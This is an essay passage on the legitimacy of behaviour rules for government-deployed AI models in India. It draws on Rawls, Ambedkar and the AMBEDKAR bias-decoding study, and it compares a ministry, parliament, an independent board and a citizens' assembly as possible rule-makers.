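The American philosopher John Rawls addressed this problem for states with the idea of an "overlapping consensus," in which citizens agree on political principles for different reasons. A Christian might support religious freedom because God wants sincere faith, a Muslim because the Quran rejects compulsion in religion, and an atheist because nobody should have to pray.

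Rawls's idea of public reason is that when officials and citizens decide fundamental political questions, they should be able to offer reasons that people of other faiths and philosophies can be expected to accept. Applied to a model, this limits the reasons behind its rules, not the subjects it may discuss. A rule against obscene abuse of Krishna could rest on the claim that a public service should not degrade any citizen's religion, but not on the claim that Krishna is God. The assistant could still explain to anyone who asks why Hindus worship Krishna.

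Critics object that public reason burdens believers more than others, because believers have to translate their real reasons into public ones and secular citizens usually don't. Gandhi attacked untouchability in openly religious terms, and Indian politics would be worse without such arguments. Rawls later allowed religious arguments at any time, as long as people also offered public reasons in due course. A similar approach would suit a behaviour specification. Anyone could submit a religious argument, but the published reason for each rule would have to be a public one. This approach still excludes people who reject equal citizenship, so it isn't neutral among all Indians.

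Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applies Rawls's ideas to AI and suggests looking for fair principles in an overlapping consensus on human rights, in what people would choose in a hypothetical situation, or in a democratic process. He also warns that agreement on a word such as "fairness" can hide disagreement about what it requires, and that governing a territory doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue for aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes, because aligning it with its user's intentions, or making it "helpful, honest and harmless", doesn't justify its behaviour to everyone it affects.

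In Rawls's hypothetical "veil of ignorance", people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of this idea with 2,508 participants. People behind the veil were more likely to choose principles that gave priority to the worst-off, and to still endorse their choice on reflection. The studies didn't test rules about religious speech, but the exercise could help there too, because a Hindu who had to choose without knowing their own religion would have reason to care how the model treats Jains and Dalit Christians.

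In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose that AI systems approximate the agreements people would reach, because real negotiation is slow and expensive. A government could use such estimates to draft rules, but its own software's guess about what citizens would accept isn't their consent and doesn't authorise anyone to decide for them.

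### Norms that belong to a job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its particular job, rather than follow the whole of ethics. They also argue that preference training often works this way already, since raters usually judge whether an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness, not whether they personally want it.

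Governments can draw on the public standards they have already written for many jobs. Since 2014 the conduct rules for India's central civil servants have required political neutrality, courtesy to the public and responsiveness to its weaker sections. A pensions assistant could start from these rules, and most of its work would not involve disputed events. If someone asked it about the 2002 violence in Gujarat, it could properly reply that it handles only pensions.

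This helps less with a general-purpose public chatbot, because people disagree about what its job is. Some would want it to act like a patriotic teacher, others like a librarian. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people it affects negotiate its standards. That requires someone with the authority to run the negotiation and declare a result.

### A public constitution for models

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) gives the most detailed proposal for such a process. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks a company's published constitution makes its model less opaque because people can read and debate the principles. But he objects that people still can't see how the model reached a particular answer, and that the principles don't come from any political community. He therefore proposes that the public help write a constitution that all the most advanced models in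 a country would have to be trained on.

Drafting would begin with a public education campaign, after which citizens would contribute through hearings and online consultations. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives would then write the text in private, and the public or an elected body would debate and ratify it. An "AI court" would hear complaints and publish its decisions. Developers would use those decisions to train later models, because retraining a model after every ruling would be impractical.

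Abiri calls this a thought experiment, and it assumes that training on a constitution works as developers claim. Models don't always follow such texts, so a citizen could get a clause adopted and see little change in the model's answers. The drafters would also settle the hardest disputes during the private stage. Privacy makes compromise easier, but a minority would want to know who had agreed to drop its clause. Publishing the drafters' reasons and votes afterwards would be a sensible middle course.

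In India, extending the constitution to private models would probably restrict companies' speech on grounds that Article 19(2) does not list. Limiting it to government-deployed models largely avoids this problem. For those models, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) recommends statutes or formal agency rule-making, and would require public authorship only where a system significantly affects speech, opportunities or legal outcomes.

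Abiri's definition of legitimacy as people's belief that power is rightful creates a difficulty. He cites survey research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone made people more accepting of policies, including online censorship. If belief were enough, a government could produce legitimacy with a well-designed rulebook. Abiri calls this risk "legitimacy-washing" and also asks that citizens be able to challenge a decision, have someone impartial review it, and get a remedy that can change the rule as well as the answer. A citizen who receives a slanted letter that an official drafted with Indus has no obvious way to do any of this.

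### Constitutional morality

B.R. Ambedkar gave an Indian account of why majorities need limits when he introduced the draft Constitution on 4 November 1948. He borrowed the phrase "constitutional morality" from George Grote, a British historian of ancient Greece. It meant respecting the constitution's procedures even when one's opponents are using them, while remaining free to criticise everyone in power. He told the assembly that this was not a natural sentiment and that Indians had yet to learn it.

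In the same speech, Ambedkar described India's majority as basically communal and not political, which makes its minorities permanent. He concluded that the majority had a duty not to discriminate against them.

Ambedkar's definition also counts against the reported Indus instruction not to add "though critics disagree" to a court ruling, because he saw criticising the authorities as part of respecting the constitution.

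Judges have since given "constitutional morality" a broader meaning. In 2018 the Supreme Court relied on it to decriminalise gay sex and to open the Sabarimala temple to women, in both cases against what many people considered moral. Critics fear that the phrase lets judges present their own opinions as the Constitution's. The nine-judge bench is now considering, among other questions, whether "morality" in Articles 25 and 26 includes constitutional morality. A developer who told a model to follow constitutional morality would be taking a side in an unresolved dispute.

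### Steering a model by the Constitution

*A Multi-level Bias Elimination through a Decoding Approach with Knowledge Augmentation* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) presents AMBEDKAR, a system meant to apply Articles 14 to 17 of India's Constitution. These articles guarantee equality before the law, prohibit discrimination, promise equal opportunity in public employment and abolish untouchability.

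Between May 2024 and January 2025, the researchers collected articles from English-language Indian news outlets and hid the names of communities. This produced about 46,000 test passages covering six religions and 136 castes. They also translated the passages into Hindi. A model had to rewrite each passage and fill in the missing name. Its bias score was the share of names it guessed correctly.

AMBEDKAR intervenes while a model is writing, without retraining it. At each step the model proposes several likely next words. A second model, the verifier, calculates how probable each word is in the original passage (p) and in a version with a key word reversed, such as "peaceful" for "violent" (q). The researchers had trained the verifier on 10,000 questions and answers about the four articles. The system then picks the word with the smallest change:

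> change = ½ p × ln(p ÷ m) + ½ q × ln(q ÷ m), where m = (p + q) ÷ 2

AMBEDKAR compares each word's probability of filling the blank in "As a ___ contesting elections, I feel discriminated" with its probability when "discriminated" is reversed to "privileged". Using invented probabilities, if "Dalit" falls from 0.30 to 0.02, its change score is about 0.07. If "teacher" falls from 0.05 to 0.04, its score is about 0.0003, so the system writes "teacher" because its score is lower. AMBEDKAR also wrote "teacher" in one of the researchers' own examples.

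The scores fell for all three pairs of models they tested on religion:

| Writing model and verifier | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large | 37.9% | 20.2% |
| GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6% | 9.3% |
| OpenHathi and gpt-oss-20b | 36.8% | 24.0% |

OpenHathi is an early Hindi model from Sarvam. The system slowed text generation by only about 6 per cent. But the Constitution contributed less to these results than the system's name suggests. In a test that removed parts of the system, using an untrained verifier to compare words cut the average score for religion from 75 to 37 per cent. Training the verifier on the four articles reduced it further, to 24 per cent.

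The score is also a strange measure of bias. If a newspaper reported that Dalits had protested against a cut in job quotas, a model that guesses "Dalit" counts as biased, though the guess may only reflect who benefits from quotas. A model that wrongly guesses "Muslim" in a story about terrorism gets a bias score of zero. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not measure harms of framing and tone.

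The "teacher" example is more troubling. The completion turns a complaint about caste discrimination into a teacher's bland remark that personal identity can influence public engagement in various ways. A public assistant that did this to a Dalit candidate's speech would remove what she wanted to talk about.

### Who may say what the Constitution means

AMBEDKAR treats equality as not noticing caste. The articles it cites forbid much unequal treatment, but they also allow the state to notice caste to help disadvantaged groups. In 1951 the Supreme Court struck down Madras's college quotas for different communities. Parliament amended Article 15 within months to permit special measures for disadvantaged classes, and in 1975 the Court described such measures as part of equality rather than an exception to it. Both readings have serious defenders. In the constitutional dispute, judges heard argument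 and gave reasons, and elected members could respond. A few engineers built AMBEDKAR's reading into a formula without a comparable process.

Clearer wording cannot remove the need for judgment in applying a model's rules. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to evidence that in a substantial share of preference data the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer, so someone has to decide which answer is better. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the people who label such data to judges whose decisions nobody reviews. It warns of "alignment-washing", in which a published set of principles creates a false sense that a model is ethical.

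Schuster and Kilov conclude in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that training on a written constitution falls short of political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum reply that such training is only a technique for putting norms into a model, and that either experts or the public could supply the norms. They are right that it is a technique, but it also involves interpretation, as the Swiss team found when it had a Chinese model score answers against the team's charter. An authority that approves the text has therefore not approved every reading of it.

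Citing the Constitution doesn't give a developer authority to interpret it for everyone else. Developers may still interpret it, as officials and lawyers do every day, because somebody has to write the first version of the model's rules. They should publish their interpretation, present it as their own, and change it when an authorized body tells them to.

### Who should hold the pen

Four kinds of body could write the rules for India's government-deployed models. They differ in how easily someone can capture them, what they know, how well they protect minorities and how fast they can correct a mistake.

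| Body | Risk of capture | Expertise | Protection of minorities | Speed of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | High, since it would write rules about its own record | Knows the service and can hire engineers | Weak | Days |
| Legislature | The ruling majority usually controls it | Limited, though committees can call witnesses | Debate is public, but small communities have few seats | Years |
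| Independent public corporation | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Can build a permanent staff | Can reserve seats and hear complaints | Weeks |
| Citizens' assembly, with courts in reserve | A lottery is hard to rig, but organisers choose the questions | Members have to learn from experts | Few members from small groups, but courts can enforce rights | Months, and often years in court |

A ministry can write and change rules the fastest. In 2024, India's information technology ministry told companies to get permission before deploying unreliable models, then dropped the demand within two weeks. But a ministry is also the worst placed to decide how a model should describe the government. The American neutrality order has the same weakness.

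Parliament has the strongest claim to authority, because voters elect it and it debates in public. But members who vote against their party's instructions can lose their seats, so a majority government rarely loses a vote. Only 24 of the 543 members elected to the lower house in 2024 were Muslim, about 4 per cent. Parliament is also slow. It passed a data protection law in 2023, six years after the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right.

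India has tried the independent model in broadcasting. In 1990 Parliament passed a law to move Doordarshan and All India Radio from a ministry to a public corporation, Prasar Bharati. The law took effect only in 1997, two years after the Supreme Court had called for an independent authority over the airwaves. Its provisions look fairly protective. A panel led by the chairman of the upper house recommends most board members. The law also provides for a parliamentary oversight committee and a council to hear complaints, but no government appears to have set up either.

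Ministers also kept several means of control. The law lets the government order or forbid particular broadcasts on broad grounds, and the corporation depends on public money for most salaries. In 2018 its chairman accused the ministry of withholding that money, an accusation the ministry disputed. After his term ended in 2020, the government left the post vacant for four years.

The results on air are a warning for anyone planning a similar body for AI:

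- In 2014, under a Congress-led government, Doordarshan cut parts of an interview with Narendra Modi, then the main opposition candidate. The corporation's chief executive complained that the ministry had not given it real autonomy.
- In 2017, with Modi in power, the broadcasters refused to carry a speech by Tripura's communist chief minister unless he reshaped it.
- During the 2024 election, they made two opposition politicians remove words from their campaign broadcasts. One had to drop "communal authoritarian regime" and the other "Muslims". An official said the broadcasters were following election rules.

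Governments of both main parties benefited, which suggests that the fault is in the design, although a few incidents don't prove constant interference and broadcasters everywhere edit. An AI board would need a budget that ministers can't withhold, a deadline for filling vacancies and freedom from orders about content. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) proposes an American version with protections borrowed from the U.S. Sentencing Commission. No party may hold more than a bare majority of seats, members serve staggered six-year terms, and nobody can remove them without cause.

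Even these protections depend on the legislature leaving them in place. In 2023 India's Supreme Court ruled that the chief justice would sit on the panel that selects election commissioners until Parliament passed its own law. Parliament passed one that December and gave the chief justice's seat to a government minister.

A citizens' assembly is harder to pack, because each one draws new members by lot. India has some experience of letting ordinary people decide a religious question under a court's supervision. In 2013 the Supreme Court asked village assemblies in Odisha's Niyamgiri hills to consider whether a planned bauxite mine would violate the religious rights of the Dongria Kondh, an indigenous people who hold the hills sacred. Twelve villages met, and all rejected the mine. But these villagers were deciding a question about their own worship in open meetings, which is much easier to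 justify than having a random panel decide how a model should speak about other people's worship.

In the best arrangement, parliament would pass a statute that sets the limits and creates an independent board to write the rules. Before adopting the most divisive ones, the board would consult a citizens' assembly with extra places for small communities, and it would have to respond publicly to the assembly's recommendations. Courts would decide complaints that a rule violated someone's rights. Ministries could make urgent corrections, such as stopping a chatbot from repeating a false rumour during a riot, but they would have to log each change publicly, and it would lapse after a month unless the board approved it. This would cost more than letting Sarvam write a prompt, so it makes sense only for assistants that many citizens or officials use.

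### When a legitimate process adopts a bad rule

A fair process can still produce a cruel or false rule. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that large populations support hitting children, and that caste segregation has wide support in India. They distinguish the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces, and want minimum standards that no vote can lower. A model should pursue competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. People can choose freely among options that meet the minimum standards, such as individualist or family-centred career advice.

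Critics call this floor a Western product. Kazeev and Phan accept that it comes from a tradition, but reply that each part can be judged against something other than opinion. Accuracy, for instance, can be judged against reality, which makes their reply convincing for facts. If Parliament required public assistants to say that nobody died in Delhi in 1984, the statement would be false even though the law was legitimate. Legislators have authority over what the state does, including whether its pensions assistant discusses 1984 at all, but not over what happened that year.

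Kazeev and Phan similarly argue that a model may omit what the law forbids it to mention, preferably while disclosing the omission, but should not assert something false. If a law requires a false statement, the developer must either comply and violate this minimum standard or leave the market. A public board could also challenge the law in court.

But their floor is too low for a country like India. An assistant could meet it while describing only the riots that Muslims started, as long as its sentences were true and broke no law. The floor also doesn't clearly rule out endorsing caste segregation, though they say it should. They write that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark and "must be aggregated", which would make women's equality depend on how many people support it. Constitutional rights fill this gap. Besides accuracy, the process should respect equality before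 the law, the ban on untouchability and freedom of conscience, whatever assembly members or survey respondents prefer.

Judges can misread rights and a board can get facts wrong, so the statute should require the board to publish its evidence, hear outside challenges and review every rule after a few years. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because earlier generations accepted serious injustices without noticing them.

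### Ratings as evidence

Such a system can still add up preferences, as long as the totals inform decisions rather than replace them. Ratings can settle matters of style and show where people disagree. If Tamil and Hindi speakers rate the same answer very differently, the board can take that disagreement to an assembly for discussion.

Frazier and Reddie suggest a more ambitious use, in which a panel drawn by lot would study a hypothetical case, hear competing arguments and give a reasoned decision. Models would get the same material, and officials would compare each model's conclusion and reasoning with the panel's. The cases would stay secret until the test so that companies couldn't train models for them. A close match would count in a model's favour, but officials could still choose another model if law or expertise justified it. This discretion guards against a danger that Frazier and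 Reddie acknowledge, which is that the test rewards a model for sharing the public's mistakes.

On questions that split the public, the board would ask whether a model can state each side fairly instead of looking for an average view. In India, people who call the violence of 2002 a pogrom and people who reject the word could each rate how well an answer presented their own view. The board could require a minimum score from both groups, and it should correct a false sentence even if both groups liked it.
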